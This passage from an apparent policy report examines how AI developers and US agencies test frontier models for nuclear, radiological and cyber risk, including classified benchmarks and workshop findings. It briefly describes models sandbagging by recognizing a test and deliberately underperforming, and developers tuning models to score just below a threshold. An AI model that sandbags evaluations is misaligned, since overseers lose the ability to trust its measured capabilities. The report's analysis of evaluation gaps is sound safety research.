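- Measurable: OpenAI can "construct or adopt" tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could be the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Net new: people could not already do the same thing with the tools of about 2021, at that scale or cost.
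- Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm is felt at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI explains the move without specifying which criterion nuclear risk fails. It writes that basic information on weapon design is public, but the knowledge needed to make a working weapon is extensive and classified. Weapon builders also face large physical barriers, such as getting fissile material and specialized equipment. OpenAI concludes that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context".

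A nuclear explosion is about as severe and irreversible as anything on the company's list, and the physical barriers make it less likely but not impossible, so OpenAI seems to have demoted the risk largely because it could not measure it. The reasoning is honest as far as it goes, since a company cannot keep a promise to track something it cannot measure. But the company's lack of a clearance does not reduce the danger. The second criterion also allows OpenAI to "adopt" a test, which could be one that the NNSA had built and ran. OpenAI's reason therefore holds only as long as it has no such arrangement.

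The explanation is worse for radiological weapons. OpenAI moved them down together with nuclear weapons, but its stated grounds, classified design knowledge and scarce fissile material, apply only to nuclear weapons. It had also spent the previous winter testing radiological knowledge from open sources. A better reason might be that a dirty bomb would rarely kill thousands of people. However, it could make part of a city unusable, and the policy also counts economic damage. OpenAI instead says that it will give nuclear risks priority in its research because they are probably much more severe, although it is less able to study them alone than radiological risks.

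For a Tracked Category, OpenAI measures each new frontier model before release, publishes results for major releases, and withholds a model that reaches the High threshold until its safeguards are good enough. Because of the demotion, nuclear and radiological risk has no High or Critical threshold in the new policy. OpenAI defines the ability of concern as one that would enable a radiological threat, or that would enable or significantly speed up the development of a nuclear threat or access to one, "while remaining undetected". If a model had this ability, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards and consider further action in consultation with US government bodies. It also promised to work on threat models and better tests, share summaries where feasible, and keep checking that its models refuse dangerous requests about building weapons.

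The effect was visible within days in OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first under the new policy. It assesses the models against the three Tracked Categories without using Hecla's questions. Readers lost a way to compare these models with o1 just as OpenAI's models were getting noticeably better at science.

OpenAI's more recent statements about dangerous requests describe how its models respond to them. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, on the model OpenAI released in September 2026, reports that Astra responds more safely than its predecessor to difficult requests from real use and red-teaming, including cases where the danger lies in the wider context rather than in an explicit request. That should help against someone who hides a weapons project behind ordinary engineering questions. But the claim covers harmful requests in general, and it concerns what Astra is willing to write,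 not what it could tell a user who got past its safeguards. A note added on 9 September to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting. The note is about tests of Astra's alignment, but the caution applies equally to nuclear refusals.

### Models on the Venado computer

OpenAI does work with the national laboratories, whose scientists could fill the gap. On 30 January 2025 it announced an agreement to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. The planned uses included basic science, energy and nuclear security, the last of which covers reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear weapons and materials. OpenAI said it would review the uses selectively and that its own researchers with security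 clearances would advise on safety. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network.

OpenAI's deployment on Venado has a different purpose from the Claude pilot, although both put a commercial model in front of weapons scientists on government computers. The scientists on Venado use the model for help with their own work. Red-teamers test whether a model would help the wrong person, so they have to imagine a user with less knowledge, no classified documents and a reason to lie. If a model saves a Los Alamos physicist a week on a simulation, that shows something about uplift for Los Alamos physicists but very little about uplift for anyone else.

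Scientists who use a model daily for months might still notice if it produces something that ought to be secret, perhaps sooner than a tester working through a list. But this would count as a safety test only if someone asked them to report such cases, recorded how often they happened, and told OpenAI enough to act on.

OpenAI does not seem to have thought the agreement settled the matter. In the cards it published in February 2025, a few weeks after the announcement, it still wrote that a comprehensive evaluation "will require" collaboration with the Department of Energy. In April it promised to talk to national security officials about how best to assess nuclear risks. Both statements suggest that the tests had not yet begun on Venado.

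Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb, had studied an OpenAI model for misuse before, but in biology. In July 2024 the two announced an evaluation of how GPT-4o might help people with laboratory work. For its tests of nuclear risk, OpenAI had help from a fellow at MIT.

### The place of nuclear risk at other developers

Amazon's policy covers nuclear weapons, but the company did not report testing for them. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) applies a CBRN threshold that a model crosses if it gives expert-level, interactive instruction, beyond what public tools offer, that lets a non-expert reliably produce and use such a weapon. The paper reports four automated benchmarks. Two measure hazardous knowledge of biology and chemistry, and two test whether a model can find and fix mistakes in laboratory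 procedures. The closest they come to a nuclear subject is radiochemical separations, which the paper mentions in describing the knowledge questions.

The human testing was narrower still. Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, chose 120 prompts, 60 on synthetic biology and 60 on microbiology and delivery systems. Nova Premier answered 78 of them directly, including 44 that experts had said it definitely should not answer. The firm concluded that the model routinely showed an ability necessary, but not sufficient, to cross the threshold "for biological threats". Krishna and colleagues nonetheless declare the model within the whole CBRN threshold and safe to release.

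They give no reason for leaving out nuclear and radiological tests. The threshold's wording may make them seem unnecessary, because almost no advice would let a non-expert reliably build a nuclear bomb. But that wording leaves out a state that has some expertise and material and wants to finish sooner, the case that concerned Judge Warren and that Anthropic's old CBRN-4 threshold was meant to cover. A non-expert making a dirty bomb, however, does fit the wording. A lack of contacts is unlikely to explain the omission, since Amazon's cloud business later built the NNSA's new classified cloud with the agency.

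Google DeepMind has moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI, at least in the risk categories it names. Its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 covered biological weapons but not chemical, radiological or nuclear ones. In February 2025 the company replaced this with a single CBRN level for all four, which a model reaches if it could significantly help someone with few resources to cause mass casualties. The company did not argue the nuclear case separately. The outside benchmarks it reported for Gemini 2.5 later that year covered biology and chemistry, as Amazon's had.

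Anthropic's system cards contain no nuclear scores because the company relies on the NNSA. That doesn't explain why its policy thresholds in 2026 are labelled chemical and biological only, since a company can commit to act on a danger that someone else measures. For instance, Anthropic could promise not to release a model if the NNSA warned that it gave substantial help with a weapon. OpenAI could do the same if it had a similar partnership.

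Smaller developers may not address nuclear and radiological risk at all. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, groups its risk evaluations under biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyber offense. Beam is an open-weight model with about 500 billion parameters. It refuses or deflects 88.9 percent of harmful requests, averaged over several kinds of harm, but anyone who downloads it can remove the refusals with further training. With a model like this, the only lasting protection is a lack of the knowledge needed to help, and a nuclear knowledge test is meant to measure whether the model has that knowledge.

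So a CBRN label on a policy is poor evidence that anyone has tested for radiological or nuclear risks. OpenAI's current label is less reassuring than Amazon's, but it more accurately describes what the company can do.

### Cheap tests first, experts afterwards

In *Benchmark Early and Red Team Often* (2024), Barrett, Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested running open benchmarks frequently while a model is in development and sending the models that score high to experts for closed red-teaming. Open benchmarks are cheap but have to leave out sensitive details, which closed red-teaming can include at a much higher cost.

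OpenAI's policy has a similar structure. Every covered model goes through "scalable evaluations", automated tests with pass marks that the company sets in advance. If the results leave doubt, its internal safety group can order a "deep dive", which may involve expert red-teaming or outside evaluators. OpenAI applies this procedure to its Tracked Categories, which have not included nuclear risk since April 2025.

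The scheme is attractive for nuclear risk because weapons specialists are scarce. The NNSA cannot question every model from every company, but a company can run 309 multiple-choice questions overnight. Barrett and colleagues made their advice conditional on researchers first putting a range of models through both kinds of test and checking that the scores correlate.

Even if benchmark scores correlate strongly with true danger, experts who test only the highest-scoring models will probably miss some dangerous ones. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and the experts have time to test the 20 with the highest scores. If scores and danger are both normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.8, which would be very good for a test of this kind, the experts will miss about 2 of the 10 dangerous models. At a correlation of 0.6, they will miss about 4. Nobody has published the correlation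 for nuclear tests. OpenAI reported both benchmark and expert results for o1 and o3-mini, and the two conflicted. With only two models, this is weak evidence against a strong correlation.

A high correlation among past models could also be misleading. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so almost any two tests will rank models in a similar order. For safety purposes, the benchmark needs to identify a model that is unusually dangerous for its general ability, and a correlation that comes from general progress is not evidence that it can.

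The clearest gap in an open test of nuclear danger is that it cannot cover secret information. Two models that both know the open literature perfectly would get the same score even if one could also infer a step that governments have kept out of it, because Hecla could not write a question about a step he did not know. Adding more questions of the same sort would not separate them.

The multiple-choice format is also a problem, because each question tests one step and a weapons project has many. Suppose a project needs 20 correct answers in a row and nobody checks them along the way. A model that is right 74 percent of the time would complete the chain about once in 400 attempts. At 95 percent it would succeed 36 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 82 percent of the time. In real projects people notice mistakes and try again, but the example shows why an easy test stops being useful at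 high scores. On 87 questions, the difference between 95 and 99 percent is three or four answers, which could easily be due to chance, even though the practical danger may be rising fastest in that range.

A model might also score lower than it should because it refuses some questions, which a marking program counts as wrong, or because it recognizes a test and deliberately underperforms. OpenAI calls deliberate underperformance "sandbagging" and lists it among its Research Categories as well. The company's policy is to test versions that almost never refuse, with the best available tools, and to treat any result as a lower bound. This is a good rule, but the policy states it for Tracked Categories, and a smaller developer might not follow it.

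Open tests are much better at clearing weak models than strong ones. Leading models have improved so much since early 2025 that most would probably score near the top of both of Hecla's sets, and all of those would then be referred to the experts. The screen would still be useful for the many smaller and open-weight models whose developers have never spoken to the NNSA, if those developers ran it and someone at the agency had time to assess the models it flagged.

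## Testing for theft and sabotage without classified information

Jake Hecla's questions for OpenAI had to stay within the open literature on weapons. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum (the AI developers' industry body) and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) tried to avoid that limit by leaving out weapon design and asking whether an AI model could help someone steal the material for a bomb or sabotage a nuclear facility. People without a clearance can discuss much of this, and the organizers also considered it more urgent than weapon design.

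### The 2025 workshops

Austria's foreign ministry and an American research centre, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, set up the VCDNP as a non-governmental organization in 2010. The VCDNP and the Frontier Model Forum brought AI developers and nuclear security experts together for two virtual meetings, in July and October 2025, and also consulted people from both fields separately. Lackner and Kara (2025) published the results that December in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*. The two organizations also held a half-day meeting and a panel discussion in person on 2 December, with panellists from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the police organization INTERPOL, an Austrian research institute and the Forum.

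These were discussions, and nobody reported testing a model at them. The December events took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The published accounts of the virtual meetings don't name the experts either, or give the number who held each view, so a reader can't tell whether "some experts" means two people or half the group. Anonymity probably made people more candid.

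The Forum paid for the workshops. Its member companies fund it through fees, and a board of their representatives oversees it, according to its *Our mission*. Lackner and Kara describe their report as independent research. Lackner used to be a senior nuclear security officer at the IAEA, but Kara sat on the December panel as the Forum's AI Safety Manager, so the funder employed one of the two. They conclude that the work of reducing the risk will fall "disproportionately" on the nuclear security community, which suits the companies that paid. They argue that nuclear facilities are too varied and too secretive for a developer to block every kind of misuse, and that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. Those reasons seem sound despite the funding.

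Lackner and Kara considered two outcomes. One is the theft of Category I material, the treaty class for plutonium and enriched uranium that could lead most directly to an improvised weapon. The other is sabotage that releases enough radiation to harm people outside the facility. They left out the AI systems that facilities install for their own use, which an attacker might exploit. They also left out sites that hold strong radioactive sources, which excluded ordinary dirty bombs. They said they made both omissions to keep a first project clearly defined.

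### The case for putting material first

Lackner and Kara accept that a modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond any non-state group, but they think such a group could possibly build a crude device from public information. If so, more help with the design adds little, and the main obstacle is getting the material. Most of it sits in facilities with armed guards, barriers and computer security, so a model would help a terrorist group most by helping it get past those protections. A saboteur has to get past them too, so testing whether a model helps with this covers both theft and sabotage.

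Experts can discuss how to protect a facility without explaining how a bomb works, so an AI developer could start testing for theft and sabotage risks without access to Restricted Data.

The premise about design relies partly on Lawrence Livermore's Nth Country Experiment, which the National Security Archive (2025) has documented with declassified papers. The name refers to the question of which country would get the bomb next. In the spring of 1964, the laboratory asked physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon using only open literature. Three physicists worked on it, though not all for the whole time. The work was planned for one year but lasted until 1967. The physicists received clearances at the start because the law would treat any design they produced as secret, even though every source was public.

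They succeeded, at least on paper. They learned this only after their final briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, a veteran weapons designer there, told them that their device "would have made a pretty impressive bang". Their supervising committee had communicated with them only in writing, so that nobody could hint, by looking surprised, that they were on the right track. Livermore evidently believed that even an expert's reaction could reveal a secret. The NNSA faces the same problem when it comments on a company's work.

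The experiment is good evidence that public sources were enough for some people to design a nuclear device, even in the 1960s. It is weaker evidence about what a terrorist group could do. Nobody built the device, and the physicists were playing the part of a small country, with laboratories, factories and a government to pay for them. When asked, Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and the laboratory had chosen them for their ability to do independent research. He also argued that passing on knowledge and understanding is much harder than passing on blueprints. The physicists' summary report supports the material-first argument in one respect, because it lists producing the plutonium as the largest expense.

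Wier and Bunn (2006) wrote in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction* that a nuclear attack might be among the hardest missions a terrorist group could attempt. But they saw "few grounds for confidence" that a highly capable group would fail to make a weapon if it obtained enough nuclear material. Bunn later told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that making the material is well beyond the ability of any plausible terrorist group, and that it took more than 90 percent of the work and money in the Manhattan Project. A group that wants a bomb would therefore have to steal the material or buy it from someone who had stolen it.

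*Nuclear Terrorism*, a review essay from the same year as Wier and Bunn's article, argues instead that other writers had greatly exaggerated the threat of terrorists building a crude weapon from scratch, though it does not dismiss the danger.

This dispute affects what an AI developer should test. Suppose a group has a 1 percent chance of getting the material and then a 50 percent chance of turning it into a working device, for an overall chance of 0.5 percent. Perfect help with design and construction could at most double that figure, while help that raised the chance of getting the material to 5 percent would multiply it by five. With these invented numbers, testing should focus mostly on the material. But if the group's chance of building the device is only 5 percent, a model that raised it to 50 percent would make the group ten times as likely to succeed, even without helping it get the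 material. So a developer can safely leave design out of its tests only if Wier and Bunn are roughly right about how easy it is to build a device.

A model helps by providing information and reasoning, but much of what protects nuclear material is physical. The Frontier Model Forum says that physical barriers and mature security rules make the risk from AI lower in the nuclear field than in biology and cybersecurity. The largest obstacle to theft or sabotage may therefore be one that a model can do little about. If so, smaller obstacles that consist of knowledge would matter more than their size suggests, because a model could help someone overcome them.

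### Where the experts expected uplift

Lackner and Kara divide an attack on a facility into three stages: choosing a target, planning and acquiring skills, and carrying out the attack. The experts generally agreed that a model would help most with the first two. The third will probably require an attacker to be physically present, at least at the facilities where an attack would do the most harm.

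The experts were mainly concerned that a model can combine scattered public information. The civil nuclear industry publishes a great deal because regulators, courts and local residents expect it to. Each document may be harmless, and until recently the collection was too large and technical for almost anyone to use without specialist help. A model can read and connect all of it, and perhaps guess what officials have blacked out. The experts expected this to help an attacker pick a weaker target or plan faster, but not to produce entirely new kinds of attack. Morland's article raised the same worry about combining public facts, but here a model would select them.

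The experts also mentioned a model's ability to write code for cyberattacks, perhaps in support of a physical attack, and to write convincing messages that deceive or recruit a facility's staff. Developers already test for some of these abilities for other reasons. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the experts repeatedly compared the risks to those facing other critical infrastructure, such as power grids. This similarity makes the subject easier to study, since a company can reuse some of its cyber tests, but it also makes it hard to say what a specifically nuclear test should contain. Much of what a thief would need to know has nothing to do with physics, whereas a biology test can cover dangerous knowledge specific to biology.

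The experts disagreed about how much of this is new. Some pointed out that computers could sift large amounts of data long before the latest AI models, so a determined group might already have had most of the benefit. Lackner and Kara leave the question open. The workshops collected only opinions, but a controlled comparison could have reduced the uncertainty, for instance by giving one group of people a new model and another group older software and an ordinary search engine.

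### Secrecy at the facility

Secrecy is still a problem for tests that leave out weapon design. The Frontier Model Forum says that much of the critical information about security procedures, weak points and expected threats is "either sensitive or classified", depending on the country and the facility. It adds that without realistic information of this kind, a developer will struggle to understand how harm could occur, design a good test, or decide what result should cause alarm. OpenAI had acknowledged the same gap in its o1 system card.

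To test the experts' main concern, a company could ask a model to study the public record on a real facility and report its weaknesses. The model might give a confident, detailed answer, but the company could not check it, because only the operator and its regulator know whether the weaknesses exist. If they do, the company now holds a document that nobody should have written. The law is probably less of an obstacle here than with a bomb design, but the practical problems are much the same.

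Security specialists could instead invent a facility, decide where its weaknesses are, and check whether a model finds them. They would know all the correct answers and have no real secret to protect. But the experts were worried about what a model could extract from thousands of real documents, and an invented facility has no public record. The specialists would also have to write a large false archive, with contradictions, dull passages and missing pages, because a test on a short, tidy archive would be weak evidence of what a model could do with real records. This is a lot of work, but it seems the most promising way to test for the danger without putting anyone at risk.

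An operator could also run the test on its own site. It could give a model the public documents and have its security staff judge the answers, since they are allowed to know what is true. The Forum leans toward this approach, suggesting that it may be better to stress-test the security of facilities than the abilities of AI models. The operator would learn about weaknesses it could fix. The developer would learn much less, because the operator could not explain which answers had been right. Anthropic has this problem with the NNSA, and it would recur here with every operator and national regulator. To reach a general conclusion about its model, a company would have to collect vague summaries from many bodies that had each used a different test.

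Lackner and Kara recommend regular informal meetings where AI developers and nuclear security specialists could share sensitive information without attribution. The specialists could describe believable threats in general terms, and the developers could explain what their models can actually do. This would help both sides, especially since very few people know both fields, but it would not establish whether a particular model had passed a risk threshold.

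They also ask regulators to reconsider how much information they publish, given what a model can now do with it. Publishing less would protect against every model, including those whose developers take no precautions. However, information already online will be hard to withdraw, and people who live near a reactor have good reasons to read about its safety.

### State programmes

The material-first argument applies to terrorist groups but not to governments. A government that wants a bomb will usually make its own plutonium or enriched uranium, or divert some from a civil programme it already runs. Because it controls the guards on that material, a test of whether a model can help someone get past them does not measure what such a government could do with the model.

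Judging by Bunn's figure for the Manhattan Project, obtaining nuclear material is the largest part of the work for a state too. But the difficulty for a state is producing the material, which takes engineering knowledge, equipment and years of effort that it would prefer to keep secret. Restricted Data also covers production, so the unclassified approach can't test whether an AI system helps a state with its largest obstacle.

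A developer that studied only theft and sabotage could find its model harmless on both and still not know whether it could help build a nuclear weapon in the kind of medium-sized state that worried Judge Warren. There are few such states, and most have their own scientists, so a model might help them only a little. But a state that is already partway to a weapon is much more likely than a terrorist group to finish one.

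### How better models could change the obstacle

Lackner and Kara describe design knowledge as already public, at least for a crude device. Frank's view of the Livermore experiment suggests a distinction they don't make, between having that knowledge and being able to use it. The documents were public in 1964, but it took unusually able people to turn them into a design. If ability was the limiting factor, a model could supply some of it without revealing anything new. A weaker team with a good model might then do what three of the best young physicists in the country once did. Models in 2026 reason much better than those available when the workshops began, so this possibility deserves more weight now.

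The order of the obstacles could also change if theft became easier or harder. If models made theft noticeably easier, more groups would obtain the material, and help with design would matter more because the next obstacle would be building something with it. Better security would make design help matter less. Any conclusion about which obstacle matters most therefore applies to a particular year. Lackner and Kara acknowledge part of this when they warn that a fixed checklist cannot keep up with models whose abilities keep changing.

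A company can test for theft and sabotage risks with outside specialists while a government agency tests for weapon design risks with its own. A good result on the first test is not a substitute for the second, though a developer might be tempted to treat it as one because it can run the first without anyone's permission.

### The evaluations proposed in January 2026

In its research update of 30 January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum listed three subjects that its future work "may focus on". The first is working with governments and civil society on shared threat models, meaning more detailed accounts of how someone might plausibly use AI in a theft or an attack. The second is shared evaluations that would test models for dangerous nuclear-security abilities without sensitive or classified information. The third is more exchange of information between the two communities. The update set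 no dates and described no test questions.

The Frontier Model Forum has not published such an evaluation. As of 10 September 2026, the January update was the only item on the Forum's *Publications* page devoted to nuclear risk. Over the same months the Forum published six other papers, on subjects including AI agents in biology, advanced cyber risks and the security of AI agents. One of them may touch on nuclear questions because it covers testing models for CBRN and cyber risks, but it focuses on how to test in several languages.

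The list may not include everything the Forum has done. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the Forum releases material on this subject only after careful expert review, because publication could reveal dangerous information or draw attention to it. Its members may be using a test that they have decided not to announce. If so, the public knows no more about that test than about the NNSA's classified ones, and the main advantage of working without classified information is lost.

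The study closest to the proposed evaluation came from a single member company, Amazon, which joined the Forum in May 2024. Amazon had reported no nuclear tests for its Nova Premier model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger Amazon study of an unreleased model, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Amazon ran the study with Nemesys Insights, the firm that had tested Nova Premier for biological risk.

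The study had 527 participants, none of them experts in the weapon concerned, who wrote plans for invented scenarios. Some could use only ordinary internet search, and others had the model. A third group planned without the model and then revised their plans with it, to separate help in writing a plan from help in improving one. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model. Gupta and colleagues counted the uplift as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans.

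The nuclear scenario concerned a smuggler who had to obtain enough material for one weapon and move it across a border. It involved no weapon design, as the Forum and the VCDNP had recommended, and Amazon could run it with private experts. The model gave no meaningful uplift. The specialists put the average chance of success for plans made with the model at about 8 percent, below the 17 percent that Amazon had set as its level of concern. Amazon derived that level from 23 known thefts or illicit transfers of dangerous nuclear material. The authorities recovered the material in 19 of them. The count leaves out undiscovered thefts, so the real success rate could be higher.

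This result is more informative than anything the workshops produced, but it does not rule out a moderate benefit from the model. In the nuclear part, 46 participants planned with the model from the start and 89 planned without it. By a standard calculation, a comparison of groups that size has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Gupta and colleagues' correction for testing many measures at once lowers that chance. They also counted uplift only if it appeared in both new and revised plans, so a model could help a good deal with first drafts alone and still pass. The scenario did not cover sabotage, and participants had hours to produce a plan, whereas a real smuggler might spend months with the model.

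The study found material uplift for radiological weapons, the only one of the four kinds to meet the full definition. Amazon then trained the model not to give the kinds of help that had caused the uplift and updated its content filters. A repeat of the test no longer showed results above the thresholds. The VCDNP and the Forum had left radioactive sources out of their workshops to keep the project manageable. Amazon's evidence suggests that unclassified tests are most likely to find a risk in this area, and that developers can act on the results without waiting for a government.

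In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI, a government center that recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran it on roughly 30 models, and that the best answered about 67 percent correctly. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them. No comparable test of nuclear theft or sabotage is publicly known. Such a test would probably need a different format, because separate questions would not show whether a model can find the one important detail in thousands of documents.

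## The 2026 executive order, its unpublished framework and the directive to Anthropic

Nobody outside the government can challenge the NNSA's tests of Claude the way a reader can challenge Amazon's smuggling study, for which Gupta and colleagues published the thresholds and group sizes. In June 2026 President Trump set up a second classified programme for testing commercial models. It concerns hacking, and the lead tester is the National Security Agency (NSA), not the similarly named NNSA. The programme is still useful evidence on nuclear testing because it shows how the government designs a secret test when the law sets fairly few limits. That same month, an order from the administration led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models.

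### The classified cyber benchmark

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, having called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The three were the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA's director) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA). A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order doesn't define further. The government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

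The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer can also help choose these partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The 30 days therefore end when the first partner receives the model, which could be some time before the public does.

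The order is less clear about who sets the threshold and who applies it. It tells the departments to "determine the threshold", then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must consult several other officials. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), interprets this to mean that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The law firm Wiley, in *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, concludes that the departments set the threshold and the director designates the models. The wording slightly favours the view that the director sets the threshold, but Wiley's reading better fits a system in which somebody has to judge individual models. The practical difference is small, because under either reading the NSA helps to build the benchmark and has final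 authority over at least one of the two decisions.

Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model. A developer may still be unable to avoid the label. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology-policy group, complained that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). He may be overstating the point, because the order describes developers asking for a decision. But nothing in the order stops the NSA from testing a model that anyone can buy or download.

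The order mentions neither DOE nor nuclear weapons. It would not cover a model that was unremarkable at hacking but unusually good at weapons physics. That combination is unlikely, since models tend to improve at most technical subjects together. More realistically, the NSA could have a very capable model for 30 days without anyone from the NNSA looking at it. The departments may bring in other agencies "as appropriate", so DOE could take part. However, the access comes with conditions on how officials may use the model, and a company that agreed to a cyber test may not have agreed to a nuclear one.

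The Congressional Research Service doubts that 30 days will always be long enough to find the risks, and notes that the order relies on money agencies already have. It also warns that gathering sensitive details about companies' models in federal systems could attract attackers. The NNSA would face the same danger if it kept copies of every leading model for nuclear tests.

### The unpublished framework

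The departments appear to have finished on time. On 3 August an official said that the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). Five weeks later, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the White House to publish the framework. Developers of open-source models had largely missed the preview that bigger companies received.

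CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, from about the same time, reported that there was still no sign of a release date. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, had written to the White House asking for the text. The White House did not respond to CBS's requests for comment. No news report from October or November records the framework's publication.

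Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say whether one took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and had found the process "productive". Outsiders cannot tell from this whether Astra crossed the threshold, what the testers found or whether OpenAI changed anything in response. The paragraph on the NNSA in Anthropic's system cards gives about as little information.

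Stan's point about smaller developers also applies to nuclear testing. A large company that has read the rules can plan a release around them, but without public guidance on nuclear tests, a small one has to guess what the government will ask for and when.

The agencies can write publicly about dangerous AI. On 16 October the NSA, CISA and NIST published ten practices for handling AI agents that act outside their instructions, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) describes. The unpublished framework may contain passages about the classified benchmark that have to stay secret, but there seems to be less reason to withhold the whole document.

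A later statement from the same circle of agencies also left out details, but with better reason. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director confirmed that American AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), the agencies concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but they did not name the affected systems. Naming them would help attackers, but without the names a bank can't tell whether its own systems are affected and has to rely on the agencies' conclusion. Readers would be in much the same position if the NNSA announced that a model posed no serious nuclear risk.

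The administration's next step relied on private auditors. On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page voluntary accord. Each company agreed to monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical threats and for unintended hacking, and to have an outside auditor check that the monitoring works. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that no federal agency supervises the monitoring or the audits. The list of threats leaves out nuclear weapons, and an auditor without a clearance could not have checked monitoring for them properly. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), sees the accord as moving in the opposite direction from the June order. On 4 October Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120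 days, by about the start of February 2027.

### An outside assessor for a secret test

The Federation of American Scientists objects mainly to the lack of outside validation. If the NSA sets the standard and also checks models against it, nobody else has both the expertise and the access to catch its mistakes. The agency would have to find its own error if, for example, a benchmark left out an important skill or a tester misread an answer. The NNSA is in a similar position with its tests of Claude.

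The Federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. Universities, companies or non-profit organizations run these centres, which do research for a sponsoring agency under long-term agreements. Its candidates are MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and parts of MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. All already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government officials would still make the final decision. The Federation accepts that the extra step would take time and money, but considers this manageable. It also wants NIST to publish the qualifications for a "trusted partner", which the order doesn't specify.

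Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are federally funded research and development centres sponsored by the NNSA, so for nuclear risk the government already uses the kind of assessor that the Federation recommends. Outsiders are still no better able to check the results. The Federation's essay on a different proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, credits such centres with both alignment to their sponsor's priorities and the independence to give objective analysis. The weapons laboratories are independent of Anthropic but much less so of the NNSA, which pays for most of their work. The Federation's four candidates would have a similar relationship with the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, and the Federation counts their existing work for the agencies as an advantage.

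A second laboratory could still catch errors. Los Alamos and Livermore already review each other's weapons work, and one could write its own test for nuclear risk without seeing the other's. If each test missed one dangerous model in ten and the errors were independent, both tests would miss only one in a hundred. The real gain would be smaller, because the scientists have similar training and have read many of the same classified reports. If the second laboratory only re-marked the first one's transcripts, it would catch marking mistakes but not questions missing from the test. The NNSA could announce that two laboratories had reached the same conclusion without revealing how.

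There is a strong case for keeping the content of either test secret. Published questions soon end up in the training data for new models, which makes a high score much less meaningful. A developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. An attacker could also learn from the questions which abilities the government's experts take seriously. The Federation seems to accept this, since it would leave the benchmark classified and give more cleared people a role in it. The Atomic Energy Act leaves the agencies little choice about keeping nuclear questions secret, but no such statute covers cyber.

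None of these arguments applies to the procedure. An agency could publish the rules for submitting a model, how long a review takes and how a developer can challenge a finding without revealing any test questions. The Center for Democracy and Technology asked for this kind of information.

Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* objects to the choice of the NSA in particular because it is an intelligence agency. The NSA defends American networks but also spies on foreign ones, so it may have a use for the abilities it is supposed to measure. The NNSA has a comparable conflict because it also builds warheads. This conflict is hard to avoid in either field, since most people who can judge a dangerous answer learned to do so by working on the weapons.

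### The dispute with the Pentagon

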